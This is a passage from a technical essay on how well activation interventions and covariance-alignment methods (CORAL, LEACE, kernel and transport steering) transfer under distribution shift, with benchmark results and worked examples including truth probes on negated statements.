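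An experiment on object detection comes closer to reusing a steering vector. It used linear discriminant analysis, in which the weight vector is C^(−1)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ is the mean for the object, μ₀ the mean for the background and C the covariance. In *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016) kept the source's difference in means and changed only the correction for covariance, replacing C_S^(−1) with C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(−1/2), where S is the source and T the target. Reusing a steering vector relies on the same parallelogram assumption, which they acknowledged may not hold.

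They tested the detectors on webcam images of 20 kinds of object. The scores below are mean average precision, from 0 to 100. The columns differ in where the covariance and background mean came from.

| Source of the object examples | 10,000 unrelated photos | The source itself | Adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered 3D models | 10.7 | 30.8 | 27.9 |
| Amazon images | 18.6 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
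| SLR camera | 37.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 |

Sun and colleagues present adaptation as a large improvement over a baseline that uses statistics from unrelated photos. Almost all of the gain came from dropping those statistics, and the target's covariance worked little or no better than the source's own.

The poor result for unrelated photos also suggests that reusing one pooled covariance for every concept in LEACE or MidSteer is risky, because a large sample does not help much if it comes from the wrong distribution.

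### Tests under common conditions

Early papers on domain adaptation often copied scores for competing methods from other papers, which may have used weaker networks or less tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) instead compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, with the same networks and tuning budget for every method. The study trained 45,900 networks using its test suite, DomainBed, which holds out one domain at a time and trains on the others.

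In DomainBed, CORAL penalizes differences in means and covariances between the training domains and uses no target data. A builder who fits an intervention before launch is in a similar position. Average accuracy was 67.0 percent with ordinary training and 67.2 percent with CORAL, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. The gap between CORAL and ordinary training stayed at 0.1 or 0.2 points when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings in other ways, including with labels from the hidden domain.

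CORAL's small lead held up in later work. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) cites it as having the best average of 14 methods in DomainBed. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023), its average was 67.5 percent, and a different way of optimizing the penalty raised that to 68.2 percent.

Results were worse on shifts that arise in practice. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabeled data to eight datasets from WILDS, a collection of such shifts. It tested CORAL on six of them, and CORAL scored below ordinary training on every one. Higher scores are better in each row.

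| Task and shift | Measure | Ordinary training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera locations | Average F1 score over species | 32.2 | 27.9 |
| Tumors in tissue slides, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation, the worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.36 |
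| Activity of molecules, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 |
| Star ratings of reviews, new reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2 | 53.3 |

The differences for tumors and land use are small compared with the variation between training runs. The animal test also put CORAL at a disadvantage because the unlabeled images came from extra cameras rather than the test cameras. But poor implementation is unlikely to explain the rest. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on labeled data from separate domains and checked their code on a standard shift from photos to sketches. On that shift, the other methods they checked did better than ordinary training, but CORAL did not.

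Data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, may be part of the explanation. On the tissue slides, it raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8 to 82.0 percent. The alterations included random color changes that imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, so augmentation had probably already dealt with much of what CORAL could have corrected. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise list augmentation among the reasons for their strong baseline.

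### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

All these results are old, and most of the networks are obsolete. In recent comparisons, covariance alignment still helps on some domain shifts, but it is rarely the best method.

In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested on the 31 office objects again with a larger network, ResNet-50. Deep CORAL averaged 79.9 percent, compared with a published 76.1 percent for the same network without adaptation. Every other method they reran scored higher. DANN, which trains the features so that a second classifier cannot tell the domains apart, reached 85.0 percent, and DSAN, which aligns the domains class by class, reached 86.3 percent. The highest score, 91.6 percent, came from a method that uses a vision transformer, so its alignment method may not explain all of the improvement.

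The most informative recent test is in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026). Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen trained networks on simulated gamma-ray spectra to identify radioactive isotopes, then adapted them to unlabeled spectra from real detectors. Deep CORAL raised accuracy in all ten combinations of two detectors and five network architectures, by 5 to 14 percentage points. With convolutional networks it was the best of seven adaptation methods, raising accuracy on one detector from 80.0 to 93.7 percent. With the other architectures, DANN or a method called DAN was better.

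Lalor and colleagues also adapted networks from one simulator to another, using mixtures of up to 14 isotopes. Deep CORAL lowered the score for three of the five architectures, and no score changed by more than two points. They suggest that the spectra of a given isotope may differ too much between the simulators, since alignment without labels usually requires this difference, called conditional shift, to be small. They also mention that estimating mixtures is a harder task.

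Their measurements complicate the first explanation. For each isotope, they divided the typical distance between spectra from different domains by the typical distance within a domain. The ratio was about 1.4 between the simulators and 1.9 between simulation and real detectors. By this measure, the conditional shift was larger in the simulation-to-real case, where alignment worked, so the form of a conditional shift may matter more than its size.

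Adding covariances to means does not always help much. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a linear kernel is a loss that compares only the means of two groups. On three transfers between sets of time series, *CPDA* (2026) reports accuracies of 92.7, 74.4 and 63.4 percent for linear MMD and 92.3, 75.4 and 65.0 percent for Deep CORAL.

### Conditions behind the successes

The clearest successes have three things in common. First, both domains contained the same classes, such as the same office objects or the same 32 isotopes. Second, much of this work controlled the class proportions. Sun and colleagues drew equal numbers of source images per category, and every product category in their review data had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. Third, the domains differed mainly in appearance, such as the camera, the background or the detector's response. The large gain in transferring from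 SLR to webcam images is the best example, because those images differ mostly in the camera used.

The WILDS datasets depart from these conditions in several ways at once. For example, the frequency of each animal species varies between camera locations. The baselines were also stronger, so we cannot tell from the losses on WILDS which condition matters most.

*RLSbench* (2023) better isolates the effect of class proportions. Popular adaptation methods often outperformed a classifier trained only on source data when the proportions stayed the same, but did worse than it when the proportions changed severely. Rebalancing the data during training and reweighting the final classifier restored the advantage. CORAL is not among the methods the paper gives as examples, but it is probably vulnerable too, because it also pools all classes when computing its statistics.

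For a language model, the favorable case would be one where users make the same kinds of requests in a new format and the model refuses about the same share of them. A new group of users who want different things would be much less favorable.

Sun and colleagues note in their 2016 chapter that CORAL captures only second-order statistics and may not preserve higher-order structure. This limits the method even under good conditions. For example, if the source features form a single round cloud and the target features form two separate clusters, CORAL can give the source the same overall spread as the target, but no linear map will split the cloud in two.

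## What means and covariances leave undetermined

Many different affine maps match the mean and covariance of one set of activations to those of another, and they send individual activations to different places. Two sets with the same mean and covariance can also have distributions of different shapes, and the difference can affect the output of a nonlinear readout.

### Many maps match the same moments

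If S and T are invertible, the matrices that turn the source covariance S into the target covariance T are exactly those of the form

W = T^(1/2) Q S^(−1/2),

where Q is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects without stretching. This is CORAL's whitening and recoloring with a turn or reflection in between. A whitened cloud has the same variance in every direction, so the extra step leaves its covariance unchanged. CORAL itself uses Q = I, and the minimal map uses the Q that moves the source least.

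Gemma's activations have 2,560 coordinates, so W has about 6.6 million entries. Matching the covariance removes about half of these degrees of freedom, leaving about 3.3 million.

In the earlier example, with S = diag(1, 4), T = diag(4, 1) and target mean (3, 0), the minimal map sends the point (1, 2) to (5, 1). A quarter turn of the source cloud also changes diag(1, 4) into diag(4, 1). With the same translation, it matches both moments exactly but sends (1, 2) to (1, 1). Other choices of Q can put the point anywhere on an ellipse around (3, 0). The minimal formula excludes the quarter turn only because it moves activations by an average squared distance of 19 instead of 11.

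For a concept map, Q determines which target activations a source activation lands near. A badly chosen Q could move the activation for an answered cooking request to where the activations for refused chemistry requests lie, and the means and covariances would still match.

For a domain map, the wrong Q can reverse the concept. Suppose the fitting prompts contain two equally common classes centered at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with identity covariance. A probe that uses the sign of the first coordinate is right 84 percent of the time. If deployment doesn't change the activations, the correct domain map leaves them all unchanged. Reversing the sign of the first coordinate matches the pooled mean and covariance just as well, but it swaps the class centers, so the probe is right only 16 percent of the time.

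The minimal map gets this case right, since doing nothing is the smallest change. Now suppose a new prompt format turns the whole cloud by 150 degrees. The pooled covariance is the same as after a 30-degree turn in the opposite direction, because a half turn does not affect a covariance. Any method that uses only the pooled mean and covariance must therefore compute the same map for both turns. A map that puts the classes on the correct sides after one turn swaps them after the other, and the minimal map is correct only for the 30-degree turn.

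Preferring the smallest change therefore assumes that deployment moves activations only a little. That is often plausible, but the means and covariances provide no evidence for it. A few labeled deployment prompts, or pairs of prompts that make the same request in both formats, would show whether the assumption holds in this example.

Higher moments can sometimes distinguish sets of activations that have the same mean and covariance. If 90 percent of the prompts belong to one class, the pooled activations have a longer tail on the side of the rare class. Reflecting them through their mean preserves the covariance but reverses the tail, which changes the sign of the third moment. If the classes are equally common, the reflected activations have the same distribution as the originals, so no statistic of an unlabeled batch can distinguish them.

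### Different shapes with the same moments

Suppose one coordinate follows a standard normal distribution on the fitting prompts but equals +1 or −1 with equal probability on the deployment prompts. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. A readout that fires when the absolute value exceeds 1.5 fires on 13.4 percent of the fitting prompts and never fires in deployment. Other distributions with the same mean and variance would make it fire more often, up to the 44 percent limit set by Chebyshev's inequality. If a monitor's threshold is set at this level using only the mean and standard deviation, its firing rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 44 percent.

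Matching a few more moments does not necessarily narrow the gap. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same first five moments as the standard normal, yet the readout fires on it 33 percent of the time. The firing rate for the two-valued variable, which matches only three moments, is closer to the rate for the normal distribution.

How much the shape matters depends on the readout. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, write a network's average loss as a sum over the moments of its inputs. The same expansion works for any sufficiently smooth readout f of an activation h with mean μ and covariance Σ:

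average of f(h) = f(μ) + ½ tr(HΣ) + terms in the third and higher moments,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ. The mean alone determines the average of a linear readout, and the mean and covariance together determine the average of a quadratic one. Matching both is therefore fairly safe when the later layers are close to quadratic over the range that the activations cover. A sharp threshold is far from quadratic.

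### What a bound on target error requires

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard result on when a classifier transfers. In the form that Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020), in *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, use, it reads

target error ≤ source error + ‖p − q‖ + λ*.

The source error, which the builder can measure, is the classifier's error rate on the fitting distribution p. The distance ‖p − q‖ is the total absolute difference between the two probability densities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. The last term, λ*, is the lowest joint error on p and q that a single classifier in the chosen family can reach.

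The bound needs its distance term because, as Zellinger and colleagues prove, any fixed classifier has some labeling, shared by both distributions, for which its error rates on the two differ by half the distance. But for whole activations, the distance is usually too large for the bound to be informative. If 2,560 independent coordinates with variance 1 each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the distance is already about 1.98, and the bound allows an error above 100 percent. Such a shift would barely affect most readouts, but the bound has to cover the worst possible labeling.

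In the reflection example, the source error is 16 percent and the distance is 0, but the target error is 84 percent because the classes are swapped. The joint error, λ*, accounts for this swap. Any classifier that labels a reflected activation correctly must mislabel the same activation on the fitting distribution, so every classifier's two errors sum to 1 and λ* = 1. λ* can't be estimated from an unlabeled batch, which is why even a perfect match of the whole distributions can fail.

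### When moments control the distance

Moments can bound the distance only under extra conditions. Zellinger (2020), in *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation*, a doctoral thesis, lists what a low target error requires besides a low source error: a large enough sample, similar moments, and distributions with high entropy. The paper by Zellinger and colleagues makes this precise for activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ be the total absolute difference between the moments of p and q, taken up to order m for each coordinate separately and expressed in a standard polynomial basis. If Δ is small enough, then

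‖p − q‖ ≤ √(2C) · Δ + √(8ε), with C = 2e^((3m−1)/2).

The constant C grows quickly with m. For five moments, √(2C) is about 66, and the theorem applies only if Δ is below about 0.00004.

Among all densities with given moments, the most spread-out one has the greatest entropy. The theorem requires the entropies of p and q to be within ε of that maximum, so ε measures structure that the moments miss. A density with two sharp peaks at +1 and −1 has far less entropy than a bell curve with the same mean and variance, and its ε is therefore large.

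Besides high entropy, the theorem requires smoothness, in the form of limits on the size of the log-density and its derivatives. Zellinger and colleagues give an example of why high entropy alone is not enough. Two bell curves with standard deviations of 0.001 and centers 0.01 apart have almost equal moments but barely overlap.

These conditions exclude most realistic activations. Because the theorem uses the moments of each coordinate separately, any dependence between coordinates counts toward ε. For a single pair of roughly Gaussian coordinates with correlation 0.8, ε is at least 0.51, so √(8ε) is at least 2.02, which exceeds the largest possible distance. With only means and variances (m = 2), the smoothness condition requires the log-density to be zero everywhere, so only the uniform density qualifies. Zellinger and colleagues note that the limits can be loosened, but the constant grows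 doubly exponentially in them.

The theorem also requires very large samples. In a worked example with five coordinates, five moments per coordinate and a very small neural network, the guarantee holds with 80 percent probability once each sample contains 6.3 billion points. Worst-case guarantees often require far more data than practice does, so this figure is not evidence that moment matching fails on smaller samples. But a builder who has matched two moments on a few hundred prompts cannot cite this theory as support.

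### Which statistics networks use

Early in training, neural networks respond almost entirely to the means and covariances of their inputs, but later the rest of the distribution's shape matters too. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and trained identical copies on synthetic imitations of those photos. One imitation drew each class from a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance, which produced blurry noise. On real test photos, the copy trained on this noise was as accurate as the original for about the first 50 of roughly 78,000 training steps, less than 0.1% of the run. Copies trained on two more realistic imitations matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The pattern was the same when training started from a pretrained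 network.

Refinetti and colleagues also worked out how the weights of a single artificial neuron change during training. The weights first align with the difference between the class means, which is the usual steering vector. They then turn toward Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects that difference for the covariance within each class, and finally toward a direction that depends on fourth-order statistics. The decision boundary stays linear, so even the best linear readout can depend on more than means and covariances.

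For the reverse experiment, Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real photos, then applied a concept map to the images: the minimal mean-and-covariance map that gave the pixels of one class the moments of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one family of networks assigned more than 40 percent of the edited photos to the new class, against 10 percent by chance. Sensitivity to low-order statistics then declined, and by the end of training, at about 65,000 steps, accuracy on such tests was often below chance. Sensitivity declined little on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where the mean and covariance are enough to generate recognizable images.

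Belrose and colleagues prove that, for language models, the moments of token embeddings correspond to the frequencies of tokens and token combinations. They generated text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs, and measured the Pythia models' loss on it throughout training. The loss fell until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The second fall probably came from in-context learning, since in the largest model the loss also began to drop over the course of each sequence.

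These experiments changed the inputs of networks, whereas interventions edit internal activations. This matters because each layer can turn a difference in the shape of a distribution into a difference in means. If a later unit outputs 1 whenever the earlier coordinate exceeds 1.5 in absolute value, and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.134 for the normal distribution and 0 for the two-valued one. This may be why mean differences in the middle layers capture complex concepts. For the same reason, a difference in shape that an intervention leaves behind can reappear as a difference in means one layer later.

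Some evidence supports matching means and covariances inside networks. Refinetti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fischer and colleagues in which means and covariances dominated the processing in internal layers, while the input layers were also sensitive to higher-order correlations. It is unclear whether this holds in large language models.

Higher-order information about a concept survives in activations after a linear edit. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three datasets, then trained small neural networks to recover the erased concept. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

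| Representations | Concept | Chance | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Male- or female-associated word | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| BERT activations for Bios biographies | Gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Sentiment-model activations for tweets | African-American or Standard American English | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and these results show that it constrains nonlinear readouts very little. But the probes were trained on the edited vectors, with about 260,000 examples for the biographies. The later layers of a frozen model have not been trained on edited vectors and may not use the information that a probe can find.

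### Matching higher moments

One response is to match higher-order moments too, but matching all of them jointly is infeasible because 2,560 coordinates have about 1.8 trillion distinct fourth-order moments. Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues (2017), in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning*, therefore match each coordinate separately. Their training penalty compares the two domains' means, variances and higher central moments, usually up to the fifth order. It divides the difference at each order by a power of the activations' range so that high orders do not dominate.

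They tested the penalty on Amazon reviews, training a sentiment classifier on 2,000 labeled reviews from one product category and adapting it to another with 2,000 unlabeled reviews. Over twelve shifts between categories, average accuracy rose from 75.2 percent without adaptation to 79.8 percent with the penalty. Matching moments only up to the first or second order gave worse results on many of the shifts than matching up to the third, and raising the limit as far as the seventh made little further difference.

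CMD is fast to compute because its running time grows only linearly with the number of samples. It misses any dependence between coordinates, including the correlations that CORAL matches. Higher moments are also harder to estimate. With 100 prompts, the estimated fourth moment of a standard normal coordinate has a standard error of about 1 against a true value of 3, while the estimated variance has a standard error of 0.14 against a true value of 1.

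### Kernels

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), mentioned earlier in its linear form, can compare whole distributions if it uses a suitable kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

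The bandwidth σ has a large effect on the squared discrepancy between the standard normal and the two-valued variable, which is 0.044 with σ = 1 but only about 0.000002 with σ = 5. Sampling noise in the estimate is on the order of one over the number of samples, so a hundred prompts could be enough to detect the difference with σ = 1 but not with σ = 5. In the Amazon test, Zellinger and colleagues found that MMD reached 78.1 percent, below CMD, and was competitive only after a search over bandwidths. MMD also has to compare every pair of samples, so the computation grows with the square of the number of samples.

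Saillenfest and Lemberger's method for erasing concepts, LEOPARD, uses Gaussian-kernel MMD. It first equalizes the means of the two classes with a version of LEACE, then searches for a projection that makes the classes as similar as possible by MMD. On the biographies, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 98.6 percent accuracy after LEACE, but only 55.9 percent, close to chance, after LEOPARD with 150 of 768 dimensions kept. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 79.8 to 65.5 percent. They used batches of at least 8,192 biographies, although batches of 512 were still effective in their tests.

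The additional erasure did not give a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which Singh and colleagues measured as the gap between men and women in how often their professions were predicted correctly. Keeping 250 dimensions reduced this gap from 0.156 to 0.106, with 70.1 percent accuracy on professions. The mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues, also applied to BERT activations, gave a gap of 0.093 and an accuracy of 78.5 percent. The comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier, while Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a neural network, which could use more of the remaining information. Still, erasing a concept more thoroughly can reduce accuracy more than the application requires.

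*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a steering method. The method scores an activation by its average similarity to examples of the desired class minus its average similarity to examples of the undesired class, then moves it in the direction that raises the score fastest. With a linear kernel, this is ordinary difference-in-means steering, but with a Gaussian kernel the direction depends on the activation. If the desired activations cluster at +1 and −1 and the undesired ones are normally distributed around 0, the difference in means is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. The kernel method pushes an activation at 0.5 toward +1 and one at −0.5 toward −1.

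The method was tested on six behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, using multiple-choice questions and a system prompt that discouraged the behavior being tested. The table gives the average probability of the answer that fits the behavior, and the average score on five tests of general ability with the intervention in place. "Clustered translations" is the method from *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*.

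| Model and measure | No steering | Difference in means | Clustered translations | Kernelized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, behavior | 21.8 | 80.5 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general ability | 71.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B, behavior | 31.7 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 81.3 |
| Mistral-7B, general ability | 69.7 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 62.3 |

The kernel method was clearly better than ordinary steering on both measures on Mistral. On Gemma, it gained three points on behavior but lost just over two on general ability. Part of the gain on Mistral came from using 50 validation questions to choose the best of several kernels for each behavior, since the standard Gaussian kernel alone reached 70.5. The 50 test questions per behavior came from the same dataset as the validation questions, so these results don't show whether the method transfers to new kinds of prompts.

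Transfer could even be worse. A translation adds the same vector to every activation, but a Gaussian kernel gives almost no signal far from the examples. Abdullaev and colleagues rescale every step to a fixed length, so their method makes a full-sized edit even where the signal is tiny. On prompts far from the fitting distribution, a few of the nearest examples could then determine the direction of the edit.

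### Flows and transport

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single edit with a learned flow called FLAS. A small network takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activation in three steps, recalculating the direction at each step. The paper evaluates FLAS on AxBench, which gives a single score from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, instruction following and fluency. On concepts absent from its training, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With Gemma-2-9B its lead was small, at 1.113 versus 1.091.

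On concepts seen in training, FLAS scored 1.025 and 1.185 on the two models, while difference-in-means steering scored 0.178 and 0.322. Taking three steps instead of one accounted for part of this gap, since a one-step version scored 0.837 on new concepts with the smaller model. But Jin and colleagues train FLAS to predict the text of desired responses, not to match distributions, and they use 16,000 concepts and 97.6 million trainable parameters for the smaller model. FLAS began to outperform prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. The large gain therefore comes from training on behavior as well as from a more flexible map, and someone with a few hundred prompts for one concept could not reproduce it from scratch.

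Activation Transport, the family of methods that includes Linear-AcT, adjusts the spread of each coordinate as well as its mean. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.144 and 0.270 when applied at a single layer, slightly below difference-in-means steering, which shifts only the mean, on both models.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, return to matching distributions with a method called COBRAS. They rescale activations to a common length, which changes little because lengths at a given layer vary by only a few percent. They then look for the random process that carries the undesired distribution to the desired one while staying as close as possible to undirected diffusion (a Schrödinger bridge problem). Like the minimal map, this method favors small changes when selecting among many possible transports, but it uses the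 whole sample instead of just means and covariances. The solution assigns a weight to each fitting example, and the intervention moves a new activation toward nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones.

Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS outperformed earlier steering methods in nearly all pairings of four models with helpfulness, truthfulness and detoxification tasks. It also largely preserved performance on unrelated tests, which several of the earlier methods seriously reduced. A support gate helps with this. It measures how close a prompt's activation lies to the fitting examples, compares that with held-out prompts of the familiar kind, and weakens or skips the edit if the new prompt is too unusual. This prevents harmful edits on unfamiliar prompts but leaves those prompts with little or no steering, so an application that needs the behavior on them still needs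 fitting data that covers them.

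## When the same behavior is represented differently on new prompts

A domain map can match the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean and covariance, and still reverse every prediction. Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The source activations are uniform between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. The target activations are uniform between 1 and 2, but their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it.

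Every target activation lies above −1/2, so a classifier that follows the source rule labels them all 1 and is wrong half the time. The obvious domain map subtracts 2 from each target activation, which makes the two distributions identical, so all their moments match. But the shifted target activations have label 1 below −1/2, the opposite of the source rule, so matching raises the classifier's error from 50 to 100 percent.

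Ben-David's bound hides this failure in the term λ*, as it did in the earlier example of reflected activations. Before the shift, λ* was zero because a classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every activation in both domains correctly. The shift puts activations with opposite labels in the same place, which raises λ* to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ* with the average disagreement between the two domains' labeling rules. Under covariate shift the rules agree, so this term is zero and matching the distributions is enough. But the rules must agree on the activations the readout receives after any domain map. In the example, one rule fits both domains before the shift, but no rule does afterward.

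Replacing each target activation h with its reflection, 1 − h, would also have matched the distributions, and the classifier would then have made no errors. Preferring the smallest change leads to the translation instead, because the reflection moves activations slightly farther on average (a mean squared distance of 4.33 instead of 4). A single labeled target activation would be enough to reject the translation here. Each class makes up half of each domain, so the errors don't come from a change in class proportions, which Zhao and colleagues treat separately.

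### When a concept map carries over

For a concept map, the error in the mean has an exact formula. Let s and t be the means of the starting class and the desired class on the fitting prompts. The map sends h to W(h − s) + t. Suppose that in deployment the mean of the starting class moves by d and the mean of the desired class by d'. The map then sends the starting mean, s + d, to t + Wd, but the desired mean is now t + d'. The map misses by

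Wd − d'.

For mean matching, W = I and the miss is d − d'. The miss is zero exactly when both classes move by the same vector, however far they move. This is the parallelogram assumption from the first section.

Matching the covariance as well removes this protection. With W = diag(2, 0.5) and both classes moving by (2, 0), the miss is (2, 0), as large as the shift.

Covariance matching transfers better when the class with the larger spread also moves farther. In the same example, the desired class has twice the standard deviation of the starting class along the first axis. If the starting class moves by (2, 0) and the desired class by (4, 0), the mean-and-covariance map is exactly right and the translation is off by 2. Along this axis, the mean-and-covariance map is closer than the translation when the desired class moves more than 1.5 times as far as the starting class. Along the second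 axis, which W halves, the map is closer when the desired class moves less than 0.75 times as far.

Which case is more likely depends on what causes the shift. Suppose the fitting prompts vary in length, and each extra page moves the activations of refused requests twice as far as those of answered ones. The activations of refused requests are then more spread out in that direction, and their mean also moves farther if users write longer prompts. The fitting covariances contain the information needed to predict this. If a new chat template instead adds the same vector to every activation, the translation is the right choice, and the fitting covariances don't help predict the shift.

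A builder can estimate d fairly easily, since most deployment prompts belong to the starting class. Estimating d' requires examples of the desired behavior on deployment prompts, which is the empty cell in the first section's table. Until someone collects those examples, the choice between the two maps rests on an assumption.

Erasure is robust to more changes than steering is. LEACE removes the difference between class means, δ = t − s, and in deployment that difference becomes δ + d' − d. If M is the matrix part of the LEACE edit, then Mδ = 0, so the difference that remains after the edit is M(d' − d). This is zero whenever d' − d is a multiple of δ. LEACE therefore still removes the mean difference if that difference grows, shrinks or reverses, and fails only if the difference is no longer a multiple of δ. A steering vector misses the desired mean in all of these cases.

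An intervention that doesn't match the behavior's representation on new prompts can still produce the behavior, because the mismatch may lie in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviors of Llama-2-7B-Chat using seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions depending on the prompt type, yet they steered about equally well. A difference in direction is therefore a reason to test an intervention on new prompts, but it doesn't prove that the intervention will fail.

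### True and false statements with "not"

Negation is a well-studied case in which the two classes, here true and false statements, move differently. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded activations at the final period of statements about which country a city is in, with and without the word "not". In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the direction for affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles deeper in the network and aligned in still later layers.

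Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early arrow for affirmative sentences may partly track how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in the true sentence that Beijing is in China and in the false sentence that it is not. They also found that the log probability Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with truth for affirmative sentences about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Fitting a vector only on affirmative sentences cannot separate truth from features like these.

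Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, model the activations with two directions:

activation ≈ group mean + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The group mean is the average over all statements on one topic in one form, either affirmative or negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

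In this model, if the group mean moves by m from affirmative to negated sentences, the mean of the false statements moves by d = m + 2t_P and the mean of the true statements by d' = m − 2t_P. A steering vector fitted on affirmative sentences is therefore off by d − d' = 4t_P on negated ones. Because m cancels, a domain map that removes it does not reduce this error.

For example, let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and set both group means to zero. True and false affirmative statements are then centered at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the steering vector is (2, 4). Adding this vector moves the center of negated false statements from (−1, 2) to (1, 6), but negated true statements are centered at (1, −2).

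The same model predicts that, along the affirmative vector 2(t_G + t_P), true negated statements score 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) higher than false ones. A probe that uses this vector therefore ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, and backward if t_G is shorter.

Recent measurements fit this prediction well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences about cities. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so they scored the false statement higher in nearly every pair. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related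 variance and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and the probes began to transfer to negated sentences.

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of a closely related model because true and false statements separate best there. This evidence suggests that good separation on the fitting prompts is a poor guide to which layer will transfer. A builder who has already recorded activations can avoid this mistake with little extra work by comparing several layers on a second kind of prompt.

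Probes generally transfer better in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the corresponding negations. The probes did no better than chance on any topic with Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on four topics with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, however. They also used only one layer per model, again chosen by how well the classes separate, so some of the probes that failed might have worked at a different layer.

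### Changes of task, instruction and format

The direction that represents truth also changes with what the model has to do. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts about cities transferred well to conjunctions of two such facts, but poorly to statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on an easier counting task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain linear information about truth, but in a different direction.

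Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained the probes again. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones over much of the network, and the old probes lost accuracy sharply at some layers. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were close to each other. An intervention fitted on bare statements will therefore probably transfer poorly to a system that asks the model for a judgment, but rewording the question may matter little.

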